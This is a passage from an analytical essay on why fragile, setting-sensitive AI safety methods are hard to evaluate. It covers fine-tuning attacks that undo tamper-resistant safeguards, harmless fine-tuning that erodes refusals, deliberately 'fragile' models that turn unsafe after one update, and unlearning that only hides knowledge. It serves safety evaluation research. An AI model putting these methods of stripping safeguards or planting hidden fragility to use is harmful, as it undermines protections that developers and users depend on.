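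The wording of a test question can matter as much as the attack. Qi and colleagues raised the score of the first released version of TAR from near 25 per cent to over 45 per cent without any fine-tuning, by putting bare questions in the model's normal chat format and reading its full answers. A second version, which TAR's inventors trained on cleaner data, fixed this but produced a lot of nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions. The 2024 version of the paper gives its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as 4.8 per cent, compared with 74.4 before TAR. On MMLU, the general knowledge test that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to check for side effects, the score fell only from 65.7 to 55.0.

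Both safeguards probably hide the harmful knowledge rather than remove it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on data that contained none of that knowledge, the models largely recovered it. This would explain why settings chosen by other people matter so much. There are many ways to recover knowledge that is still in the model, and the defender has to block all of them.

These retests used released models at fixed settings, so they do not show that RepNoise or TAR would fail at every setting. Qi and colleagues say the methods might still improve. But a better setting would have to keep working when the attacker changes the seed, data or code, and a developer who tunes against one run of one attack cannot tell whether it does.

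### Customers who mean no harm

Customers who mean no harm can weaken a safeguard without noticing. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of harmless questions and answers. They used five seeds for each pair of model and collection and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters) after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. They made another 50 by fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

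They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests at two temperatures, 0 and 0.7, and recorded the share that each model fulfilled. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and at 0.7 it sometimes picks others.

Fine-tuning on the original answers made both models substantially more harmful in every case. The other factors had less regular effects:

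- **Seed.** In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, at a temperature of 0.7. That is a difference of about 40 requests.
- **Epochs.** Further passes either made the models more harmful or left them at the raised level. Earlier studies had disagreed about this.
- **Temperature.** The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

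The nine-point gap is the largest of 40 comparisons (two models, two collections, five epochs and two temperatures), so a typical gap was smaller. Even so, if a new safety method lowered the score by five points in a single run, a lucky seed could account for the whole improvement. Fraser and colleagues note that someone who had trained only one Llama model might have reached the wrong conclusion about temperature, because the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped. Even repeated tests of one unchanged model gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning.

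If the seed belongs to the deployer's own training run, the deployer can train five models, measure each one, choose the safest for release, and retest it on fresh questions to correct for luck in the first test. This works because the released model has the same parameters as the tested one. It doesn't help with a customer's later training run, which will have its own seed and data. The data may matter more than the seed, since the Llama model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on human-written ones.

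### What tests of a fixed model can show

A developer might hope to predict the effect of later training by testing the model very thoroughly before release. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that one common kind of test cannot do this. A black-box test puts questions to a model and looks at the answers, but not at the parameters. Bakman and colleagues call a model aligned if it never gives any answer on a list of forbidden ones. They then consider a single update,

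new parameters = old parameters − α × gradient of the loss on the update data

where α is the step size and the gradient shows how the loss changes with each parameter. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model can be aligned before this update and give a forbidden answer after it, whatever is on the list and whatever the update data. No black-box test of the original model can rule this out, even with unlimited questions.

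Two models can compute the same answers from different parameters. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and outputs w₂ × w₁ × x. In model P, both parameters are 1. In model Q, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both models return x for every input x, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. We then train each model for one step on the input 1 with the target 2, using a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. In model P, both parameters become 1.1, and the output for an input of 1 rises to 1.21. In model Q, w₁ becomes 10.01 and w₂ becomes 1.1, and the output for the same input rises to about 11.

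The proof uses this trick with matrices instead of single numbers, and the matrices are chosen so that the jump lands on a forbidden answer. A second theorem states that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

These theorems show that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. To see whether they could occur among real language models, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well with their current parameters and badly after one update on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

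| Data used for the single update | Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary Mistral-7B | Fragile Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The 32 examples used to build the fragile model | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other examples from the same collection | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| A different collection of general instructions | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
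| Mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one, so a customer who compared them on this test would have picked the wrong model. But the effect mostly disappeared when the update used mathematics problems, and Bakman and colleagues could not produce it at all with a step size ten times smaller. They also did not build the fragile models with the exact construction from the proof, so the models' answers before the update differed somewhat from those of ordinary models. A thorough enough test might in principle detect the fragile models.

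Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training commonly produces such extreme fragility. They think it may produce milder forms, such as a model that becomes unsafe after many harmless updates or a few malicious ones. The immediate danger is therefore a supplier who builds a fragile model on purpose. A customer with access to the parameters can partly guard against this by making the planned update on a copy and testing the result. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns tests done before the update. But the developer of an open-weight model would have to test every update that anyone might make.

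### Claims with stated limits

A safeguard doesn't have to resist every attack to be useful. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. People buy these safes even though the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

Tamirisa and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way. They consider only attackers who fine-tune the model with a reasonable amount of computing power, such as enough for 500 training steps. Someone with a significant fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, they reason, could train a model without safeguards instead. The 2024 preprint claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the published paper claims hundreds. A stated limit makes A smaller in the formula at the start of this section,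 so the guarantee is easier to meet.

A safeguard can also be valuable because it makes attacks more expensive. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, an attacker should expect to pay c/p for a success. At $100 an attempt, a defence that stops four attacks in five raises the expected cost from $100 to $500, and one that stops all but one in a thousand raises it to $100,000. The first would deter a merely curious person, and the second would deter most individuals. But if a successful attacker publishes the altered model, everyone else can download it for free.

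A stated limit answers the objection about other people's choices only if something keeps those people within it. A safe rated to resist attack for 15 minutes is useful because a guard or an alarm may bring someone before the time runs out. An attacker with an open-weight model works on a private copy, so nobody will interrupt them after 500 steps.

A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can enforce limits on the training settings. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, which capped one of the settings and ran a safety evaluation on the result. Unlike the two open models, GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect additional safeguards, but OpenAI does not disclose enough about the process to show why. When the deployer controls the training, it can choose some of the customer's settings, so tuning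 is again a reasonable answer to hyperparameter sensitivity.

A limit can also work without enforcement if people have no reason to cross it. Qi and colleagues say that protection against accidental damage by honest customers would be useful progress, as long as developers don't present it as protection against attackers. Such protection still needs testing. RepNoise would not have met even this weaker standard, because the model largely resumed answering harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A claim that a model is safe as released has the same weakness for a customer who intends to fine-tune it, because the claim doesn't cover fine-tuning.

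If an attacker can cross a limit with almost no effort, the limit merely excludes the likely failure. No attacker would agree to keep the training examples in their original order, so a defence that holds only for that order provides no security. A defence that fails at a higher learning rate has much the same problem, because changing the rate takes a few seconds. Most of the altered attacks that Qi and colleagues used against TAR needed about as much computing as the originals.

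The same claim can therefore describe safeguards of very different strength. Suppose two safeguards resist 500 training steps, but one fails at 600 and the other at 500,000. An attacker needs 20 per cent more computing than the stated limit to break the first, and a thousand times the limit to break the second. Developers could tell these cases apart by continuing their attacks past the limit, with several seeds, and publishing the point at which the safeguard first fails.

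## The reply that all deep-learning methods need tuning

People who defend fragile safety methods can answer that few deep-learning methods would pass the same test. PPO and its variants needed separate tuning in each environment to perform best. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites several studies that found most reinforcement-learning algorithms sensitive to their hyperparameters, and adds that their ranking varies widely between environments. In the full search behind *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the choice of hyperparameters mattered much more than the random seed.

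Needing careful tuning can't be enough reason not to rely on a method. If it were, we would have to reject the fragile safeguard, most of its possible replacements, and the ordinary training that produced the model. Hardly anyone accepts that, because people rely on carefully tuned models every day.

Some also complain that testing a new method at poor settings is unfair, because researchers may reject the method for a fault in the settings. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested Fanchuan, a leading entry that had beaten more than a thousand others in an unlearning competition, on a second dataset. They tried three values for each of three learning rates, all close to the ones that had worked before, and found no good combination. They warn that a poor result after so little tuning does not mean the method can't do well on that dataset.

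### Why a poor score is useful

The counterargument is that bad tuning can be harder to detect in a safety method than in a capability method. A translation model trained with the wrong learning rate translates badly, so the developer sees a low score and tries again. A badly tuned safety method may look the same as a well tuned one until it fails.

Suppose a developer compares two learning rates on a 500-question test, and the model's true accuracy is 90 per cent at one rate and 80 per cent at the other. The ten-point gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the developer will almost certainly pick the better setting.

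Now suppose the developer compares two penalty weights, also running 500 tests on each. At one weight the model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, and at the other once in 1,000. The developer has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure at either weight. They would then probably choose the more useful model, which is often the one with the weaker penalty.

Both methods in this example are sensitive to their settings. Only the capability method gives the developer a way to notice.

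### Safety failures that are easy to see

The rejoinder doesn't apply to every safety method, because many safety failures are easy to measure. If a penalty makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests, a developer can send it 1,000 harmless requests and count the refusals. At a true refusal rate of 5 per cent, the standard error is only 0.7 percentage points. A developer can measure a screening classifier's false alarms by running it on ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Both problems also stay visible after release, because customers will complain about them.

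A simulated robot that must avoid collisions is another easy case, since the simulator can count them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends considering both reward and safety constraints when choosing hyperparameters, and notes that a model with slightly lower reward but far fewer violations may be better to deploy. Developers can then use the number of violations as another score for detecting bad settings.

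Still, measuring false alarms and needless refusals reveals only whether a safeguard is too strict. A classifier that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-alarm rate, so the developer also needs to measure how many attacks it misses, which can be much harder.

Capability failures can be hidden too. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compared the models that scored best in validation with those from the same pool that did best in deployment. On a task called Hydrophobic Core, the best models in deployment typically had about twice the learning rate and four times the network width of the best models in validation. This difference was consistent across repeated experiments, so a developer who trusted validation would have erred in the same direction each time. The researchers found no comparable mismatch on their molecular tasks.

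The need for tuning is a bigger problem when developers can't see the failure a bad setting causes soon enough to correct it. This can happen with capability methods too, but safety methods are more often meant for failures that developers can't see.

### Rare, concealed and future failures

The 500 tests above missed a rare failure. More testing would help in that example, but testing before deployment has limits, which is the third premise of the argument.

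More tests of the same kind don't help if the failure is concealed. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, includes a check on the metrics researchers use to decide whether a language model has forgotten something. The team collected about 400 models that had been through unlearning, and kept those that seemed to have forgotten the material without losing more than 20 per cent of their usefulness. They then trained these models on the forgotten material for a single pass, and compared how quickly each relearned it with how quickly a model that had never seen it learned it.

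On their scale, 1 means the unlearned models learned the material no faster than the model that was new to it. Five of the 12 metrics scored below 0.5. By those metrics, the models seemed to have forgotten the material, but a lot of the knowledge was apparently still there. Some models also showed signs of regaining knowledge after the researchers compressed them to 4-bit precision, a routine way to save memory. A developer who tuned on one of the weaker metrics could pick a setting that hides knowledge instead of one that removes it, and would learn of the mistake only when somebody compressed or retrained the model.

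Researchers can detect some hidden failures. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) trained simple probes to look for forgotten words in a model's internal states. They also tested whether random noise planted in the training data was still detectable after unlearning. Their method, PINT, made the noise undetectable while keeping 91 per cent of the original model's usefulness, compared with 63 per cent for the best of the six other methods. But they caution that passing current benchmarks does not prove that the information is unrecoverable.

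A failure may also depend on something that doesn't exist yet, such as a tool that the developer will connect to the model next year. The developer can't learn from any score today that a penalty weight is too low for that tool. The comparison with ordinary deep learning is weakest here, because the developer of a translation model could wait for bad translations and retune, while a single failure of a safeguard might do irreversible harm.

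### How the search range can decide the winner

Even when everyone can see the failure, a comparison of two methods can go wrong because somebody has to decide which settings to try. Suppose algorithms J and K get these scores:

| Learning rate | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 84 | 78 |
| 1 | 70 | 88 |

A researcher who searches from 0.01 to 0.1 finds that J beats K by 84 to 78. Another who searches from 0.1 to 1 finds that K beats J by 88 to 84. Each researcher used the same search range for both algorithms and reported the results honestly.

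In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) reproduced a well-known case of what they call hyperparameter deception, where the conclusion of a comparison depends on how the hyperparameters were tuned. An earlier paper had trained an image classifier, VGG16, with several optimizers and found that simple ones did better than Adam, which adapts its step size for each parameter. That paper had tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. Cooper and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment, but when they also tuned a hyperparameter called ε (epsilon), the simple optimizers' advantage essentially disappeared.

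Adam's update, slightly simplified, explains how this could happen:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

People usually treat ε as a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ε is enormous, the square root hardly matters and the denominator is almost constant. With a learning rate raised to match, Adam then behaves much like Heavy Ball, one of the simple optimizers in the comparison. Cooper and colleagues eventually used values of ε from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², which few people would think of trying.

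Repeating every run with more random seeds would only have given a more precise answer for the hyperparameter range the researchers had already chosen, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that a statistically significant result can create false confidence for this reason.

### A demon that chooses the search

Cooper and colleagues wanted a rule for drawing conclusions that would be reliable whatever search range was chosen. They imagine a demon that runs the searches. Within a limited computing time, t, it can choose the ranges and random seeds, run more searches and delete results it doesn't like. We see only the records it hands over.

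Their logic has two main symbols. For any claim p, such as "J performs better than K":

- ◇ₜ p means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make p true, and that takes time t or less on average.
- B p means that we conclude p from the records.

A way of drawing conclusions is non-deceptive if

¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p)

If the demon can make us conclude p, it must not also be able to make us conclude the opposite. The VGG16 experiments break this rule, because one search range leads us to conclude that simple optimizers beat Adam and another leads us to conclude that they don't. Cooper and colleagues chose this kind of logic over ordinary statistics because researchers don't draw their search ranges from any known probability distribution.

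The defence is to be more sceptical. Let B* be the conclusions of a cautious reader:

B* p = B p ∧ ¬◇ₜ B ¬p

The cautious reader accepts p only if an ordinary reader would accept p and the demon could not have made the ordinary reader accept ¬p. Suppose the demon could make the cautious reader accept p and could also make them accept ¬p. The first requires that the demon be unable to make the ordinary reader accept ¬p, while the second requires that it be able to. This is a contradiction, so the demon can't have both powers.

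In practice nobody can check everything a demon might do. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a version for random search, in which a researcher runs R groups of K trials and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is non-deceptive if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ (gamma) limits how much the allowed searches can differ. No allowed search may be more than e^γ times as likely as another to try any given setting. The square root is good news for honest researchers, since a demon with 100 times as much computing time requires only ten times as many groups. But γ matters a great deal. With ten trials in each group, raising γ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the number of groups by about 90.

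If one search can try settings that another never tries, γ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. This was the case in the original dispute about Adam, where one search kept ε at its default and the other did not. The theorem covers only moderate differences between searches, so researchers still have to agree on roughly which settings to search.

Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version on VGG16. They moved the range for ε until Adam's performance started to get worse, then ran 200 random trials for each optimizer. They drew 10,000 small samples from the results and recorded the majority verdict in each. About 79 per cent of the samples favoured the conclusion that plain gradient descent was no better than Adam, and 83 per cent favoured the same conclusion for Heavy Ball. Both conclusions would be accepted at a threshold of 75 per cent agreement, but not at 90 per cent.

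They advise researchers to state how they chose their hyperparameter ranges and to make the ranges wide enough to include settings at which performance starts to degrade. This is also good advice for comparing safety methods, but researchers can follow it only for failures they can measure, because they can't see where a method starts to degrade if the failure is hidden.

### Equal opportunity for each method

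Researchers often tune their new method carefully but run older ones at default settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that such a comparison measures tuning effort as much as the algorithms' quality. It recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily the same settings. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) also recommends standardising the search space, budget and tuning method across everything being compared, including the older methods.

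Methods given the same budget may not all keep to it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that received the same time limit. Two treated it as a hard limit, but the researchers' own system checked it only to decide whether to continue a loop, so it could run over. The results were extremely statistically significant, but that didn't show that the comparison had measured the right thing. Reporting the time each system used would have exposed the difference.

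The size of the tuning budget also matters when every method gets the same one. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning* found that the ranking of algorithms on simulated control tasks kept changing as the budget grew, even after their scores had begun to level off.

The choice of baselines can also make a safety method look better than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is unsurprising if a new method causes fewer violations than PPO without any safety constraint, and suggests comparing the method with other constrained methods and a simple rule-based safety controller. A fair test of a fragile safety method would also give those baselines a proper hyperparameter search.

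### The unlearning competition

In 2023, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held its first competition on unlearning. Nearly 1,200 teams wrote programs to remove some people's photographs from a model that guesses age from faces. The organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, scored each program with

final score = F × (accuracy on kept data / retrained accuracy) × (accuracy on test data / retrained accuracy)

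F measures forgetting. The organisers compared many unlearned models with many models retrained without the photographs, and F is high if an attacker looking at the outputs can't tell the two groups apart. The fractions lower the score of a program that damages the model's accuracy.

After the competition, the organisers wanted to know whether the leading entries were better than existing methods. The entrants had developed their programs by improving the same score used for this comparison, which gave them a strong advantage. The organisers therefore tuned the existing methods "optimistically", by calculating the final score at each combination of settings and keeping the best. For most methods, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations. They scored each combination ten times, using 512 unlearned models each time, so tuning one such method took 138,240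 unlearning runs.

The competition's organisers explain that if they had tuned the existing methods less extensively, they might have wrongly concluded that the competition had produced better ones. Several of the leading entries still beat the existing methods, and this result is more convincing because the existing methods were tuned so extensively. The organisers had also rescored the entries on a fresh division of the data before awarding prizes, so that nobody could win by fitting the public leaderboard.

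Tuning a method against the evaluation score is a good way to find out what the method can do, but not what a deployer will get, because computing the score requires hundreds of retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning is not always practical and call for ways to choose settings that need less compute.

Their experiment on the second dataset, which contains handwritten characters, is closer to the deployer's situation. They first reused the old settings unchanged. An entry called Sebastian, which resets 99 per cent of the model's main weights and then retrains it on the data to be kept, did by far the best. Fanchuan did badly even with light retuning. A deployer who couldn't measure forgetting on the new dataset would have good reason to prefer Sebastian, even if extensive tuning might improve Fanchuan.

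### A rule for choosing settings can change the ranking

Shkabrii and colleagues warn that the criterion for choosing a setting can change which unlearning method looks best, citing *OpenUnlearning*. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials. They chose settings by combining measurements of how much the model had forgotten and how useful it remained. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model that a developer would not normally have.

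They then ranked the tuned models both with and without counting privacy. The combined scores are harmonic means, which are low if any one part is low. Higher is better in every column except forgetting, where going far beyond the retrained model's 0.31 can harm privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Usefulness | Privacy | Score without privacy | Score with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
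| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

GradDiff drops from first to last among the eight methods when privacy is included in the ranking. It suppresses the unwanted material too strongly, which harms privacy just as the strong setting did in the earlier unlearning example. The model's privacy score was 0.10 before unlearning, and the four methods that ranked highest on the visible measurements all lowered it. A developer who picked any of them would have seen good results while making privacy worse.

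These figures come from ranking the same tuned models by two different final scores. Dorna and colleagues also state that changing the rule for choosing settings can alter the ranking significantly. As an invented example, suppose one of GradDiff's trials had used a milder setting and scored 0.31 for forgetting, 0.95 for usefulness and 0.60 for privacy. Its overall score without privacy would be 0.47, so the search would choose the setting that scored 0.87 instead. With privacy included, its score would be 0.50, close to RMU and SimNPO. In that case, GradDiff might be a decent method whose settings were chosen by a bad rule.

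Shkabrii and colleagues try to avoid the problem by running many settings instead of choosing one. They ran about 2,400 across their methods and benchmarks, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between forgetting and usefulness. This is fairer to methods that a single selection rule would disadvantage, and it can show that a fault isn't due to poor tuning. In one test, a model had to forget people's occupations but remember what they had studied. RMU cut the model's accuracy on what they had studied from 99 to 19 per cent. PINT kept it at 97 per cent, and a search over RMU's settings did not close the gap.

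A deployer still has to pick one point on the curve. If privacy isn't on either axis, the curve won't help them choose a setting that protects it.

### The luckiest of 40 settings

The best score in a long search is partly luck, and a simple case shows how much. Suppose a developer tries 40 settings that are all equally good, and that each measured score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer keeps the highest score. On average it exceeds the true score by

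overstatement = σ × cₙ

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise and cₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Settings tried (n) | cₙ | Overstatement when σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

If the score is a failure rate, the error makes it too low. A safety method with a true failure rate of 10 per cent at all 40 settings would appear to fail about 3.5 per cent of the time at the best one. If a researcher tries 40 settings for a new method and only one for an old method that is just as good, the new one will appear to be 6.5 points better.

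The developer can remove this bias by retesting the chosen setting on fresh data with new random seeds. The new score is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of nine fresh tests would have a standard deviation of only 1 point.

This bias is largest when all the settings are equally good. In real searches some settings are plainly better, and the same one tends to score best despite the noise. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks to see how much researchers gain by choosing settings on the test set. They tried 30 settings in each search and compared the test accuracy of the setting that scored best on the test set with that of the setting that scored best on a separate validation set.

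The gain was real but usually small. For 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 48 per cent of the searches produced no gain, nearly always because both sets led to the same setting. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as the researchers tuned them all the same way.

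These were all capability tasks, and the validation and test data came from the same pool, so the validation score was a noisy measure of the right thing. A fresh test can correct for that noise, but not for tuning a method on false answers in a quiz when the danger is deception in a negotiation.

Equal tuning also doesn't quite cancel the bias when one method is fragile and the other isn't. Suppose method W has a true score of 80 at all 40 settings, while method N has a true score of 80 at one setting and 50 at the other 39. With the same noise as before, the best score for W will average 86.5. The best score for N will average 80, because only one of its settings has a real chance of winning. A researcher who compares these scores will think W protects better, although both protect equally well at their best settings. W does have the real advantage of being easier to tune, but the 6.5-point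 gap comes from noise and would disappear if both winning settings were retested.

### What the reply establishes

The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject a method just because it needs careful tuning. If the deployer can see the failure and correct the setting before it does much harm, sensitivity is a practical drawback, like extra computing time, and the method may still be worth using if it protects better than its rivals. A critic who wants to reject such a method for its poor results should first tune it about as thoroughly as its rivals were tuned.

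Developers can usually tell when they have tuned a deep-learning method badly, so the fact that other methods need tuning is no reassurance about a method whose failures are hidden. The same method can have both visible and hidden failures. A developer can tune an unlearning method for usefulness like any other software, but without a retrained model to compare against, they may not know how the same setting affects privacy. Anyone who claims that a sensitive method protects against a hidden failure therefore has to choose its settings without access to some failure, as Hossain and colleagues did with their strong attack, and then show that the method still prevents it.

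## The reply that fragility can be fixed

Defenders of a fragile method can concede that it needs careful tuning today but argue that engineers will fix this. Engineers have made other methods easier to tune in at least four ways. They have rescaled settings so that the same number works on every model, built methods around fixed settings, replaced a setting whose right value nobody can know with one the deployer can state, and automated the search for good settings.

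Whether any of this helps against an unseen failure depends on what makes the working window move. The earlier formula for the deployer's error had one term for drift, but a new model and a new failure can each move the window. If the two movements are independent,

s² = s²(search) + s²(model) + s²(failure)

Suppose the search error is 0.1 on the log10 scale and the other two errors are 0.4 each. The total error is 0.57, which gives a 21 per cent chance of landing inside a window with a half-width of 0.15. A repair that removes all the drift between models cuts the total to 0.41 and raises the chance to 28 per cent. With a half-width of 1, the same repair raises the chance from 92 to 98 per cent. So removing all the drift can be well worth doing for a method with a wide window, but a method with a narrow window can remain unreliable even after that repair.

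### Telling a repair from a promise

A repair is more convincing if its inventor can explain in advance why it should work. Someone who tries twenty ways of rescaling a setting will probably find one that happens to make the best values on three datasets agree. With an explanation, other people can also work out where the repair should stop working and test it there.

The repaired method then has to succeed on new models or new failures without retuning. The choice of models or failures matters a lot. For example, after tuning in TamperBench, Booster still resisted new versions of the weak attack on one model, but not the strong attack.

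The repair also shouldn't add sensitive settings of its own. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present Cognac, an unlearning method for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. Cognac removes the effects of corrupted training data when the developer has found only some of it, and they report that finding 5 per cent can be enough. A deployer facing an unseen failure would want something close to this. On a network of researchers linked by co-authorship, Cognac raised accuracy on the two corrupted classes from 44.3 to 79.3 per cent, though accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8 to 82.3 per cent.

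Part of Cognac raises the loss on the known bad data and lowers it on the rest. These two steps need a careful balance, so Kolipaka and colleagues give each its own learning rate and tune both. They found that the rate for raising the loss should usually be the lower one, which narrows the search a little. Still, a deployer who was worried about one learning rate now has two to tune. This may be worthwhile if both rates work across a wide range of values, but finding out requires a sweep.

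### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The best-known rescaling is maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested in *Tensor Programs V*. Developers can't afford to try many learning rates on a very large model, so they would like to tune a small model and copy the result. But under the standard parametrisation, the best learning rate changes as the model gets wider.

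A single unit shows why. The unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adam, the optimizer from the VGG16 dispute, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If every input is 1 and every weight moves in the same direction, one step changes the output by the learning rate times the number of inputs. A learning rate of 0.001 changes the output by 0.1 with 100 inputs and by 10 with 10,000 inputs, so the same setting has an effect 100 times as large.

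The remedy for these weights is to divide the learning rate by the width:

learning rate = base rate × (width of small model / width of large model)

If the base rate is 0.001 at width 100, the rate at width 10,000 becomes 0.00001, and the output again moves by 0.1. μP applies similar reasoning to the starting weights and to the first and last layers, which need different rules. The developer tunes the base rate on the small model and keeps it for the large one.

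Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, without tuning the larger model directly. They reported that it beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and that tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. They had explained why the settings should transfer before they ran the test.

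*Don't Be Lazy* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that, under μP, the best learning rate can still change when a model gets deeper instead of wider, and proposed further rules to correct for depth. *Weight Decay May Matter More than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson and colleagues, 2025) found that the assumptions used to explain why μP works hold only briefly at the start of training in realistic set-ups. After that, most of the stabilising effect comes from weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. A developer who copied the learning-rate rule but handled weight decay differently could therefore lose the benefit.

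Yang and colleagues themselves did not expect settings for regularisation, including weight decay, to transfer in the same way, because the right values also depend on the amount of data. This limit matters more for safety methods, because a safety penalty is a similar addition to the training loss. μP's scaling with width controls how far one step moves the model, but it doesn't determine how much weight a developer should give to avoiding harm. It can reduce the drift in the best settings between a small and a large model trained on the same data for the same purpose, but it can't reduce the drift between a known failure and an unseen one.

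### Percentiles instead of thresholds

*UnAct* tries a similar repair in unlearning, for image classifiers that must forget a whole class. The older method, SSD, estimates how much each parameter matters for the unwanted images and for the full training set, and weakens the parameter if the ratio of the first estimate to the second exceeds a threshold. The best threshold moved from 8 to 15 to 50 across three datasets. But the ratio also depends on the batch size, the number of images averaged at a time. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 8 worked almost perfectly with batches of 256 images but badly damaged the result with batches of 64.

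UnAct, the method that shares the paper's name, ranks units in a late part of the network by how strongly they respond to the unwanted images. It weakens those above a chosen percentile, then repeats the process with a new ranking. At the 99th percentile of a layer with 512 units, it selects about six units in each round, regardless of how strong the responses are or how many images are used. The percentile fixes the number of units selected in advance, which is a reason to expect it to transfer better than a ratio.

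The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and on two versions of another collection, CIFAR-100, one with the images grouped into 20 broad classes and one with all 100 classes. They measured the distance from a model retrained without the unwanted class:

distance = |difference in accuracy on kept classes| + |difference in accuracy on the removed class|

The table gives the distance in percentage points, and lower is better. LFSSD is a version of SSD that needs no labels. The averages come from the published results for each dataset.

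| Method | Tuned on each dataset, average | One combination for all three, average | Settings from the other two datasets, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.36 | 5.27 | 32.42 |
| LFSSD | 0.24 | 2.70 | 93.72 |
| UnAct | 0.67 | 1.45 | 3.46 |

UnAct performs worst of the three methods when each has its own settings for each dataset, but best when each has to use the same settings for every dataset. The difference between the first two columns is 4.9 points for SSD, 2.5 for LFSSD and 0.8 for UnAct. This difference corresponds to the sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues, without the rescaling.

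UnAct's best settings still vary between datasets. Its best percentile was 99 on CIFAR-10 and on the 20-class version, but 90 on the 100-class version, where the best number of rounds also fell from 20 to one. The researchers accept that UnAct, too, needs tuning for each dataset. The percentile sets how many units the method weakens, regardless of what else those units do. With 100 classes sharing the same 512 units, the units that respond most to one class also serve many others. On CIFAR-10, the top quarter of units carried a share of the activity for the unwanted class that was 4.38 times as large as their share for the other classes. With 100 classes, the ratio was only 2.54.

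#### Choosing the settings without a retrained model

Measuring the distance does not require retraining a model to find its accuracy on the removed class, which is zero because a model that has never seen a class never predicts it. The paper can therefore use the rule mentioned earlier, which picks the setting that is most accurate on the other classes from those that remove the class completely.

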